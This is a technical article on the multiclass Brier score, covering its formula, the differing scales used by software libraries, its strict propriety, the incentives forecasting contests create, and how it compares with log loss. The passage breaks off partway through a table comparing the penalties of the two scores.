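# The multiclass Brier score and why it does not measure calibration

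## Scoring a probability forecast with the multiclass Brier score

The Brier score is used to grade probability forecasts once the outcomes are known. A forecaster assigns a probability to each possible outcome of an event, and the score is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, averaged over many events. Lower is better. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Machine-learning researchers now use it to compare classifiers, and forecasting tournaments use it to rank people and AI systems. It is appealing partly because it is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

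A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration affects the Brier score, but so do other things. The score alone does not show which of them caused a good or bad result, although people often treat it as a measure of calibration.

### Probability vectors, labels and accuracy

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed list of K classes. Most classifiers output a probability vector p = (p_1, ..., p_K), whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. For example, a weather model with the classes dry, rain and snow might output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for tomorrow.

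To compare a forecast with an outcome, we need both in the same format, so we usually write the outcome as a one-hot label, a vector y with a 1 for the class that occurred and a 0 for every other class. If tomorrow is rainy, y = (0, 1, 0).

The base rate of a class is its frequency in the data. If 60 days out of 100 are dry, 30 have rain and 10 have snow, the base rates are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Someone who knows nothing specific about tomorrow can still forecast the base rates, so they are a natural minimum standard for any forecaster.

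To evaluate a classifier, a researcher runs it on test cases with known outcomes, scores each case and averages the scores. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the class given the highest probability occurred. Accuracy has long misled people. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research body, gives the counts for 2,803 yes-or-no forecasts of American tornadoes that Finley made in the 1880s. He got 96.6% of them right. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the cases.

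Accuracy also ignores everything in a forecast except which class has the highest probability, so it treats (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) the same as (1, 0, 0) or (0.36, 0.33, 0.31). *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) describes an extreme case for yes-or-no questions, in which a forecaster says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't. This forecaster has perfect accuracy, but anyone who took the probabilities at face value would learn almost nothing from them.

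Researchers can use the Brier score to compare methods that have similar accuracy. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and tested them on digits rotated or shifted sideways by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell for every method and differed little between them, but their Brier scores differed clearly. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a spread of values for each network weight instead of a single value, had the worst accuracy on the ordinary test digits but the best Brier score by a wide margin under heavy distortion. It scored better because it was much less often confident and wrong.

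### The problem of hedging

Brier came to the subject from weather forecasting, where people had been arguing over how to grade forecasts for more than half a century. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) took up the complaint that a forecaster who knows the grading system may start making forecasts to suit it. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and observed that working out how different forecasts would score is often easier than predicting the weather.

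For example, suppose a weather office grades its forecasters on accuracy, and one of them believes there is a 30% chance of a tornado. The forecaster expects the best grade from saying "no tornado", and the same is true on every day when the chance is below half. The public then never hears about the 30% chance.

Brier wanted a scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He thought this was difficult or even impossible in general, but possible in one situation, when the forecaster states probabilities. His paper proposes a score for that situation.

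### The formula

For a single case, the Brier score is the sum over all classes of the squared difference between forecast and one-hot label:

$$\mathrm{BS}(p, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} (p_j - y_j)^2$$

The score of a whole set of forecasts is the mean of this quantity over the cases.

A little algebra makes the formula easier to read. Write p_y for the probability that the forecast gave to the class that occurred. That class has a label of 1, so it contributes (p_y − 1)², which expands to p_y² − 2p_y + 1. Every other class has a label of 0 and contributes its own squared probability. Adding everything up gives

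$$\mathrm{BS} = 1 - 2p_y + \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^2$$

For the forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. The score is 1 − 1.4 + 0.54 = 0.14 if class 1 occurs, 1 − 0.4 + 0.54 = 1.14 if class 2 occurs, and 1 − 0.2 + 0.54 = 1.34 if class 3 occurs. The table also gives the scores of three other forecasts. Two of them, (1, 0, 0) and (0.36, 0.33, 0.31), also give class 1 the highest probability and therefore have the same accuracy as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

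| Forecast | Class 1 occurs | Class 2 occurs | Class 3 occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.14 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the rewritten formula, the sum of squares depends only on the forecast. It measures how concentrated the forecast is, from 1/K when the probability is spread evenly to 1 when all of it is on one class. The outcome affects the score only through −2p_y, so the scores for two possible outcomes always differ by twice the difference between their probabilities. This is why the score in the first row is 0.2 higher if class 3 occurs than if class 2 does. A more concentrated forecast has a larger sum of squares, but it also has a larger amount subtracted if the favoured class occurs.

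The score also depends on how a forecaster divides probability among the classes that did not occur. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, works through a question with three possible answers where the forecast was (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and the first answer came true. The score is 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.26. If the forecast had kept 0.6 on the correct answer but split the other 0.4 evenly between the wrong ones, the score would have been 0.24. With all 0.4 on one wrong answer, it would have been 0.32.

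### Distance to a corner

With three classes, a forecast's probabilities are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Because the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, the possible forecasts fill an equilateral triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each corner is the one-hot label of one class and also the forecast that gives that class probability 1. The Brier score is the squared straight-line distance from the forecast to the corner of the class that occurred.

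The forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is about 0.37 from the first corner, 1.07 from the second and 1.16 from the third. The squares of these distances are its Brier scores for the three possible outcomes. All forecasts on a circle centered on the correct corner get the same score. For K classes, the triangle generalizes to a probability simplex with K corners, and the score is still the squared distance to the correct corner.

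The score ranges from 0, for a forecast at the correct corner, to 2, the squared distance between two corners (1² + 1²). In the rewritten formula, −2p_y is at most 0 and the sum of squares is at most 1, so the total is at most 2. The score reaches 2 only when the forecaster is certain of a class that doesn't occur. Adding more classes doesn't change the maximum.

The score of a uniform forecast depends on the number of classes. The forecast gives 1/K to each class, so p_y = 1/K and the squared probabilities also sum to 1/K. The score is therefore 1 − 2/K + 1/K = 1 − 1/K, whichever class occurs. That is 0.5 for two classes, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. A score of 0.6 is thus worse than that of a uniform forecast on a two-class problem but much better on a hundred-class problem.

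Someone who always states the base rates does at least as well as the uniform forecaster on the data those rates come from. If class j occurs a fraction π_j of the time, Brier showed that the base-rate forecast scores

$$1 - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j^2$$

and that no other constant forecast scores lower on the same cases. *Weighted Brier Score Decompositions for Topically Heterogenous Forecasting Tournaments* gives the range of this quantity for M alternatives as 0 to (M − 1)/M. The top of that range is the uniform forecaster's 1 − 1/K under another letter, and the base-rate forecast scores that badly only when all the classes are equally common. The more lopsided the classes, the lower the score that anybody can get without any skill.

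### Several scales under one name

Different fields and software packages report the Brier score on different scales. The formula above uses Brier's own scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

The most common alternative applies to yes-or-no events and scores only the probability p of "yes", as (p − y)² with y equal to 1 or 0. This one-column Brier score runs from 0 to 1. It is exactly half of Brier's version, because any error on "yes" brings an equal error on "no", and Brier's sum counts both. For a forecast of 70% on an event that happened, the one-column score is 0.09, whereas Good Judgment Open reports 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Kučinskas and his co-authors use the one-column scale for ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters. They report 0.086 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, which is 0.172 on Brier's scale. Comparing the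 0.086 directly with scores from Good Judgment Open would make the superforecasters' error look half as large as it is.

With three or more classes the single column no longer carries the whole forecast, and the conventions multiply:

- mlr3measures' *mbrier*, a function for the statistical language R, takes Brier's plain sum and runs from 0 to 2.
- tidymodels' *brier_class*, also for R, divides the sum by 2 for any number of classes. Its documentation includes a multiclass example that scores 0.202, and the same forecasts would score 0.404 in mlr3measures.
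- Ovadia and colleagues divide by the number of classes K, so that their score is a mean over classes. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) does the same and notes that its score matches the standard one only up to this normalisation. The ceiling is then 2/K, which is 0.2 for ten classes.
- TensorFlow's *tfp.stats.brier_score* leaves out the constant 1 and computes the sum of squares minus 2p_y, which runs from −1 to 1. A perfect forecast gets −1.

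The Python library scikit-learn mixes two of these by default. Its *brier_score_loss* function has a scale_by_half setting whose default, "auto", halves the score for two classes and leaves it on the 0-to-2 scale for more. Before version 1.7, the function accepted only the probability of the positive class, so it could not score a multiclass forecast. It now also accepts a matrix with one column per class. The documentation gives an example with three forecasts, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), in which the most probable class occurs each time. They score 0.06, 0.14 and 0.24, for a mean of just under 0.147, which the documentation prints as 0.146.

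By default, a forecast of (0.7, 0.3) scores 0.09 if the first class occurs. Adding a third class with zero probability, to give (0.7, 0.3, 0), raises the score to 0.18, although the other two probabilities are unchanged. Setting scale_by_half to False keeps all scores on Brier's scale.

The score for one-column input also depends on which class the column describes. scikit-learn's two-class example has forecasts of 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for outcomes 0, 1, 1 and 0, which give a score of 0.0375. If the column were read as describing the other class, the score would be 0.6875. scikit-learn infers the positive class when the labels are 0 and 1, and raises an error when they are strings. The release notes for *Version 1.9*, released on 2 June (scikit-learn, 2026), record a correction to how the function infers this class.

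The table compares the scales on one case, the forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when class 1 occurs.

| Scale | Range | Score of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Score of a uniform forecast, K = 3 | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 to 2 | 0.14 | 0.667 | Brier; Good Judgment Open; mlr3measures; scikit-learn, three or more classes |
| Sum divided by 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.333 | tidymodels; scikit-learn, two classes; Kučinskas and colleagues, two classes |
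| Sum divided by K | 0 to 2/K | 0.047 | 0.222 | Ovadia and colleagues; *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* |
| Sum minus 1 | −1 to 1 | −0.86 | −0.333 | TensorFlow |

The choice of scale doesn't matter within a single dataset, since every scale ranks the forecasters in the same order. Across datasets, division by K can reverse the order. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, tests image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. He defines the score as the plain sum, but the figures in his tables fit division by K. In those tables, always forecasting the base rates scores 9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100, after multiplying by 100. With equally common classes, Brier's scale would give 90 and 99.

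The unmodified classifiers score 0.781 on CIFAR-10 and 0.327 on CIFAR-100 in those tables, again multiplied by 100. These scores make the classifiers look more than twice as good on CIFAR-100, although their accuracy is 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 77.5% on CIFAR-100. Without the division by the number of classes and the multiplication by 100, the scores are 0.078 and 0.327, so the CIFAR-100 forecasts are about four times worse. The division doesn't distort Resin's comparisons, which are only between methods on the same dataset, but it makes comparisons between the two datasets misleading.

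One way around the problem is to report a score relative to the base-rate forecast. scikit-learn's d2_brier_score, also known as the Brier skill score, is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the base-rate forecaster's score. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that score the same as the base rates, and negative for worse ones. Division by 2 or by K cancels out in the ratio. TensorFlow's function omits a constant 1 that does not cancel, so its users have to add the 1 back before taking the ratio.

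### Classes that have an order

The score does not depend on the order of the classes. The corners of the triangle are all equally far apart, which suits unordered classes such as cat, dog and horse but not ordered ones such as cold, normal and warm. If the day turns out cold, a forecast of (0.2, 0.8, 0), with most of the probability on the neighbouring class, scores 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. A forecast of (0.2, 0, 0.8), with most of it at the opposite end of the scale, gets the same score.

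The older scikit-learn documentation called the score inappropriate for ordered variables with three or more values for this reason. Many Good Judgment Open questions have ordered answers, such as date ranges or price bands. The usual rule gives no credit for near misses on these questions, so the site uses a separate rule for them. A standard method in meteorology is the ranked probability score, which uses squared errors of the *cumulative* probabilities, here the chance of cold and the chance of cold or normal. The near miss then scores 0.64 and the far miss 1.28.

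### Brier's own forecasts

Brier illustrated his score with ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, each with a stated probability. They scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best by saying 30% every time, for a score of 1 − (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.42. Someone who relied on a long-run climate figure of 20% would have scored 0.44. Brier drew attention to the small difference between 0.42 and 0.44. A forecaster gets some credit for sensing that the coming period will be wetter than usual, even without knowing which days will be wet.

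A forecaster who always says "no rain" with complete certainty is right seven times out of ten and scores 0.6. In general, when every forecast probability is zero or one, the Brier score is twice the error rate. Brier wanted a forecaster with no skill to state the climatological probabilities rather than the most frequent class, and wrote that anyone who expected to beat the system with unjustified certainty "is fooling nobody but himself".

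By the same arithmetic, Finley's tornado forecasts score 0.068 when treated as certainties, still worse than the 0.036 for the critic's "no tornado" every time. But tornadoes followed 28 of the 100 forecasts of a tornado, and only 23 of the other 2,703. If Finley had given a 28% chance of a tornado in the first group and 0.85% in the second, he would have scored 0.031, better than the 0.036 for forecasting the base rates every time. Nobody could have known those exact percentages in advance, but the forecasts did contain information about tornadoes that the yes-or-no format hid.

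Brier also grouped a longer series of 85 rain forecasts by the probability stated and counted how often it rained in each group.

| Stated probability of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

It rained more often in groups with higher forecast probabilities, but in every group above the lowest, it rained less often than the forecaster said. When the forecaster gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. This table is separate from the score, and nobody could reconstruct it from the score alone.

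Brier warned that a table showing good agreement between stated and observed probabilities is not enough to tell how useful the forecasts are, because we also need to know how often the forecaster uses each part of the scale. The most useful forecasts are the ones near 0 and 1. His score depends on both the agreement and the spread of the forecasts.

The Brier score and calibration are still easy to confuse. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* averages a table of squared errors into a Brier score and calls that table a "calibration matrix". Brier's ten rain forecasts show the problem with that name. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecast of 30% every time is perfectly calibrated on those cases. Yet it scores 0.42, more than double the 0.19 of the forecasts that the Weather Bureau's forecaster actually made.

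## Why honest probabilities get the best expected score

Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to hedge. Statisticians later defined this property precisely. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of it, published in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

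### Proper and strictly proper

Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow will be dry, rainy or snowy with probabilities q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The forecaster can report q or any other probability vector p. For each possible report there is an expected score. To find it, take the score that p would get if class i occurred, multiply it by q_i, and add up over the classes:

$$S(p; q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \, S(p, i)$$

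When lower scores are better, a score is proper if S(q; q) ≤ S(p; q) for every p and q. An honest report then never has a worse expected score than a dishonest one. The score is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q, so any dishonest report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, so their inequality is reversed.

q can be read in two ways, and the mathematics is the same for both. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, take q to be the forecaster's own belief. They consider the phrase "true probability" misleading because two forecasters can hold different beliefs about the same event. A researcher who evaluates a classifier usually takes q to be how often each class occurs in cases of that kind.

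Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Our forecaster expects to be right 70% of the time with any report that gives dry the highest probability, so the honest report ties for the best expected accuracy with many dishonest ones.

### The proof for the Brier score

If class i occurs, the Brier score of p is 1 − 2p_i + |p|², where |p|² stands for the sum of the squared probabilities. Weighting by q_i and adding up gives an expected score of 1 − 2Σp_iq_i + |p|². The squared distance between p and q is

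$$|p - q|^2 = |p|^2 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i q_i + |q|^2$$

and substituting this into the expected score gives

$$S(p; q) = |p - q|^2 + 1 - |q|^2$$

Only the first term depends on the report p. It is zero when p = q and positive for every other p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Reporting p instead of q raises the expected score by exactly the squared distance between them.

For q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the squares sum to 0.54, so an honest forecaster expects a score of 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. The table compares this with the expected scores for some other reports.

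| Report | Squared distance from q | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.46 |
| (0.75, 0.17, 0.08) | 0.004 | 0.464 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) | 0.177 | 0.637 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.207 | 0.667 |

Doubling a forecast's distance from q quadruples the penalty, so small errors add little to the expected score. An underconfident forecast can also have a worse expected score than an overconfident one. For example, (0.36, 0.33, 0.31) has a worse expected score than a forecast that gives dry weather a probability of 1.

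The penalty is symmetric, meaning that reporting p when q is true worsens the expected score by as much as reporting q when p is true. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed that when there are two classes, any proper score with a symmetric penalty must have a penalty proportional to (p − q)², so symmetry nearly determines the Brier score.

The remaining part, 1 − |q|², is an honest forecaster's expected score, and no report can lower it. It is zero if one class is certain and rises to 1 − 1/K if all K classes are equally likely. Two honest forecasters can therefore get very different scores if one has harder questions.

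The same algebra applies to Brier's ten rain forecasts, with the observed frequencies (0.3, 0.7) in place of q. The average score of any constant forecast is its squared distance from these frequencies plus 0.42. A constant 20% chance of rain is the forecast (0.2, 0.8), whose squared distance is 0.02, so its average score is 0.44, as Brier reported.

Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a quantity that depends only on the outcome, does not affect whether it is strictly proper. The versions of the Brier score that divide by 2 or by K, or leave out the constant 1, are therefore all strictly proper.

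### Two tempting scores that fail

Replacing squared error with absolute error can give a dishonest forecast a better expected score than an honest one. The score would be the sum over classes of |p_j − y_j|, where lower is better. This equals 2(1 − p_y), where p_y is again the probability given to the class that occurred. If the true probabilities are q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a forecaster who reports q expects a score of 2(1 − 0.54) = 0.92, while a forecaster who reports (1, 0, 0) expects 2(1 − 0.7) = 0.60.

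Under absolute error, the expected score is 2 − 2Σp_jq_j, which is linear in the report. Each hundredth of probability moved from rain to dry improves the expected score by 0.01 until the probability of rain reaches zero. The best report therefore puts all the probability on the most likely class. Jolliffe and Stephenson show the same for yes-or-no events, where the best report is 0 if the forecaster's probability is below one half and 1 if it is above. Absolute error penalises honest forecasters, whereas accuracy leaves them no worse off.

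Gneiting and Raftery compared scores on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead in the first half of 2000. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model. The runs agreed too closely: the typical error of their average was 3.30 millibars, but their typical spread was only 2.13. They replaced the five runs with a bell curve around their average, multiplied the spread by an adjustable factor, and looked for the factor that gave the best average score. Four proper scores were best at factors between 1.62 and 2.41, all of which widen the forecasts. The factor was 2.18 for the quadratic score, the Brier score's counterpart for continuous quantities. The linear score, the counterpart of absolute error on class probabilities, was best at 0.05. Tuning the system with it would have shrunk forecasts that were already too narrow to a twentieth of their width.

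The other tempting score keeps the square but looks only at the class that occurred, so a forecast scores (1 − p_y)². With two classes this is the one-column Brier score, which is strictly proper. With three classes it fails. For q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), an honest forecaster expects

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.272

but the report (7/9, 2/9, 0) expects about 0.256. This is the best possible report, and it declares snow impossible although the forecaster thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of it.

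If a forecaster starts from an honest report and slightly raises the probability of class j, the expected score improves at a rate of 2q_j(1 − q_j), which is 0.42 for dry, 0.32 for rain and 0.18 for snow. Moving a little probability from snow to dry therefore improves the expected score. With two classes the rates are always equal, since 1 − q_1 is q_2 and 1 − q_2 is q_1, so a small move in either direction gains nothing. The full Brier score avoids the problem by also penalizing the probability on the classes that did not occur.

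With three or more classes, log loss is the only proper score, up to rescaling, that depends smoothly on p_y and on nothing else in the forecast. Bernardo proved this general result in 1979, and Waghmare and Ziegel also give it. To see why, suppose the score is f(p_y). At the honest forecast, the gain from raising p_j slightly is proportional to q_j f′(q_j), and honesty is optimal only if this is the same for every class, whatever q is. With at least three classes, that forces f′(s) to be proportional to 1/s, so f is a logarithm.

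### From one forecast to a classifier

A classifier makes a separate forecast for every input, so propriety has to hold for a whole function. Write f(x) for the probability vector that the classifier gives to input x, and η(x) for the true distribution of classes among inputs like x. Averaging the earlier result over inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{BS}] = \mathbb{E}\,|f(X) - \eta(X)|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,[\,1 - |\eta(X)|^2\,]$$

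No classifier can change the second term, and the first is zero only if f(x) = η(x) for all inputs outside a set of probability zero. The classifier with the lowest expected Brier score therefore outputs the true class distribution given the input. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general theorem that a score is strictly proper if and only if the true conditional distribution is the only minimiser of the expected score.

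For example, suppose that half of days have high pressure and class probabilities of (0.9, 0.1, 0), and the other half have low pressure and class probabilities of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). A classifier that outputs these vectors has an expected score of 0.18 on high-pressure days and 0.66 on low-pressure days, for an average of 0.42. A classifier that ignores pressure and always outputs the average vector, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), has an expected score of 0.56 overall. Its expected score is 0.14 worse on both kinds of day, which is the squared distance between its output and the true class probabilities.

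The penalty compares each forecast with η(x), which nobody observes because each test case has only one outcome. The calibration term of the Brier score looks similar, but it compares each forecast with the class frequencies among all cases that received the same forecast, and these frequencies can be estimated.

This result is one justification for training classifiers on the Brier score. Such training is ordinary least-squares regression on the one-hot labels, which are noisy observations of η(x) that average to η(x) over many similar inputs. But if no setting of the model's parameters reproduces η, training can at best find the member of the model family with the smallest average squared distance from it. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that, with limited data, different proper scores can lead the same model to different solutions, even though they all have the same ideal minimiser.

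The target also depends on the classifier's inputs. If a second weather model receives humidity as well as pressure, it has a different η, usually with more concentrated probabilities and therefore a lower best possible score. A model can output the right probabilities for its inputs and still score worse than a model with more informative inputs.

### The convex function behind every proper score

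The Brier score is one of infinitely many strictly proper scores. McCarthy and Savage found a recipe that generates all of them, apart from some technical exceptions. It starts from a convex function G on the probability simplex, meaning a function whose graph is shaped like a bowl, so that a straight line between two points of the graph never passes below it. The documentation of a forecasting package, scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, writes the recipe for scores where lower is better:

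$$S(p, i) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} G'_j(p)\, p_j - G(p) - G'_i(p)$$

Here G′_j(p) is the slope of G in the direction of class j.

Geometrically, with three classes, the bowl stands over the triangle of possible forecasts. Reporting p selects the flat plane that touches the bowl at p. If class i occurs, the score is minus the height of that plane above corner i. Because the plane is flat, the expected score under q is minus the plane's height above the point q. The bowl lies on or above every plane that touches it, so no plane is higher at q than the one that touches the bowl there, and reporting q minimizes the expected score. If the bowl is curved everywhere (strictly convex), each plane touches it at a single point, so the score is strictly proper.

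Gneiting and Raftery obtain the Brier score from the convex function G(p) = Σp_j² − 1. The slope of G in direction j is 2p_j, so their formula gives a score of 2Σp_j² − (Σp_j² − 1) − 2p_i when class i occurs, which simplifies to 1 − 2p_i + Σp_j². At q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), G equals −0.46, and the plane tangent to G at (1, 0, 0) equals −0.60. The gap of 0.14 is how much a forecaster who believes q worsens their expected score by reporting (1, 0, 0) instead.

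For accuracy, the convex function is max p_j, the largest of the probabilities, and its graph consists of flat faces that meet at creases. A plane that touches the graph inside a face touches it all over that face, so all the forecasts there get the same score. This is why accuracy is proper but not strictly proper.

Any bowl-shaped G gives a proper score, so people can design scores for particular purposes. Multiplying each p_j² in G by a positive weight w_j gives the weighted score Σw_j(p_j − y_j)², which is still strictly proper. An employer who cares more about errors on snow than on rain could use it without giving forecasters a reason to hedge. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) later used convex analysis to extend McCarthy's result from lists of classes to probability densities, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a version for outcomes of almost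 any kind.

### Luck, and contests with one prize

Propriety concerns the expected score, so an honest forecaster can still lose to a rival on a given day. When q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the honest forecaster scores 0.14 if it stays dry, and a rival who reported (1, 0, 0) scores 0. The rival wins on the 70% of such days that are dry but scores 2 on the other 30%, so the honest forecaster has the better average score.

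Over ten independent days of this kind, the overconfident rival still has the better average score about 15% of the time, when at most one of those days is wet or snowy. Over fifty days, the chance falls below 1%. Smaller errors take much longer to detect. The report (0.75, 0.17, 0.08) has an expected score only 0.004 worse than the honest one, and it takes roughly 1,400 days for that gap to reach twice its standard error.

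A forecaster paid in proportion to a proper score maximises their expected payment by reporting honestly. But *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) points out that most real competitions rank forecasters by score and give prizes only to the best, which can encourage big risks instead of truthful reports. The paper describes a model by Lichtendahl and Winkler in which two forecasters care partly about their own score and partly about beating each other.

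A prize for the best score can give forecasters a strong reason to report dishonest probabilities. Suppose that, in the ten-day example, a hundred people all hold the correct belief (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) about each day, and the person with the best average score wins a prize. If everyone is honest, they all tie, and each can expect 1% of the prize. If one person switches to (1, 0, 0) every day, their expected score worsens from 0.46 to 0.60, but they have a 15% chance of winning the whole prize. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but the contest rewards rank, which is not a proper score.

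### Choosing between two imperfect forecasters

A strictly proper score ranks a perfect forecaster first in the long run, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), one forecaster always says (0.7, 0.3, 0) and another always says (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.48 against 0.667, but the second has the better expected log loss. The first forecaster's expected log loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to an outcome that happens 10% of the time.

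For yes-or-no events, the Brier score can be derived from the losses of people who act on the forecasts. Suppose a town council must decide whether to salt the roads before possible snow. Salting unnecessarily has a loss of c, and failing to salt before snow has a loss of 1 − c, for some c between 0 and 1. The council then does best to salt when the chance of snow is above c. If it follows the forecast p, its loss averaged evenly over all values of c is p²/2 if it stays dry and (1 − p)²/2 if it snows, which is half the one-column Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery attribute the general form of this result to Schervish, who showed in 1989 that proper scores for yes-or-no events correspond to different ways of weighting the thresholds c. Log loss, for example, puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

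A real council has one threshold. Suppose it should salt whenever the chance of snow is above 5%, and the true chance is 8%. One forecaster says 20% and another says 0%. The 0% forecast is closer to 8%, so it has the better expected Brier score, with a penalty of 0.013 against 0.029. But if the council trusts that forecast, it leaves the roads unsalted, at an expected cost of 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.076. If it trusts the 20% forecast, it salts, at an expected cost of 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.046.

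### The Brier skill score

Some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others, which makes raw Brier scores hard to compare. Meteorologists therefore often report the Brier skill score, which is based on the ratio of a forecast's score to a reference forecast's score. Whether the skill score is proper depends on where the reference forecast's base rates come from. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that if the base rates come from other data, such as a long climate record, the reference score is a fixed number, so the skill score is a rescaled Brier score and remains proper. But if they come from the same cases being forecast, the outcomes affect both parts of the ratio, and the skill score is not proper.

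A forecaster can sometimes get a better expected skill score by reporting a probability they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the first two of four days will be dry and the third rainy, is right about all three, and thinks the fourth has a 50% chance of rain. If it rains on the fourth day, the base rate of rain is 1/2 and the reference score is 0.5. If it stays dry, the base rate is 1/4 and the reference score is 0.375. The same error on the fourth day therefore lowers the skill score more if the day is dry, because the forecaster's Brier score is divided by a smaller reference score. The expected skill score is 0.708 for an honest forecast of 50%, but 0.714 for a forecast of 43%.

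The effect fades as the number of cases grows, because a single outcome then hardly moves the base rate. Murphy found in 1973 that a skill score computed over a collection of forecasts encourages only modest hedging and is approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 or more. Gneiting and Raftery, and also Jolliffe and Stephenson, reject Mason's later claim that the Brier skill score is proper without this qualification. scikit-learn's d2_brier_score takes its base rates from the test labels, so it is technically improper, but the distortion is negligible on a test set of thousands of images.

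Meteorologists have also wanted a score to be equitable, meaning that all forecasts without skill, such as always saying 10% or always saying 60%, should have the same expected score. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score for yes-or-no events can be equitable if it is an average of separate scores for each case. A strictly proper score can't be equitable because always forecasting the base rate gets a better expected score than any other constant forecast.

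No single Brier score marks the absence of skill. If it rains on 30% of days, always saying 30% has an expected score of 0.42, always saying 50% has 0.5, and picking a probability at random between 0 and 1 has 0.667. A forecaster who scores 0.45 has negative skill relative to the first of these and positive skill relative to the other two. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more fundamental than giving all unskilled forecasts the same expected score, and suggest that a forecasting system should have to beat the best unskilled forecast before anyone calls it skilful.

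## How the Brier score differs from log loss

Log loss is the other strictly proper score in common use. For a single case, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the class that occurred:

$$\mathrm{LL}(p, y) = -\ln p_y$$

Under log loss, the forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.357 if class 1 occurs, 1.609 if class 2 occurs and 2.303 if class 3 occurs. As with the Brier score, the best possible score is 0, and researchers average the scores over cases. Machine-learning researchers often call log loss cross-entropy, and they train most classifiers by minimising it.

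### The penalty for a wrong forecast

If the true probabilities are q and the forecaster reports p, the expected log loss is −Σq_i ln p_i. An honest forecaster expects −Σq_i ln q_i, which information theorists call the Shannon entropy of q. Subtracting one from the other gives the penalty for reporting p:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, the divergence is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Log loss is therefore strictly proper. The Brier score's penalty is the squared distance between p and q. The table compares the two penalties when q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

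| Report | Brier penalty | Log loss penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.17, 0.08) | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.015 | 0.023 |
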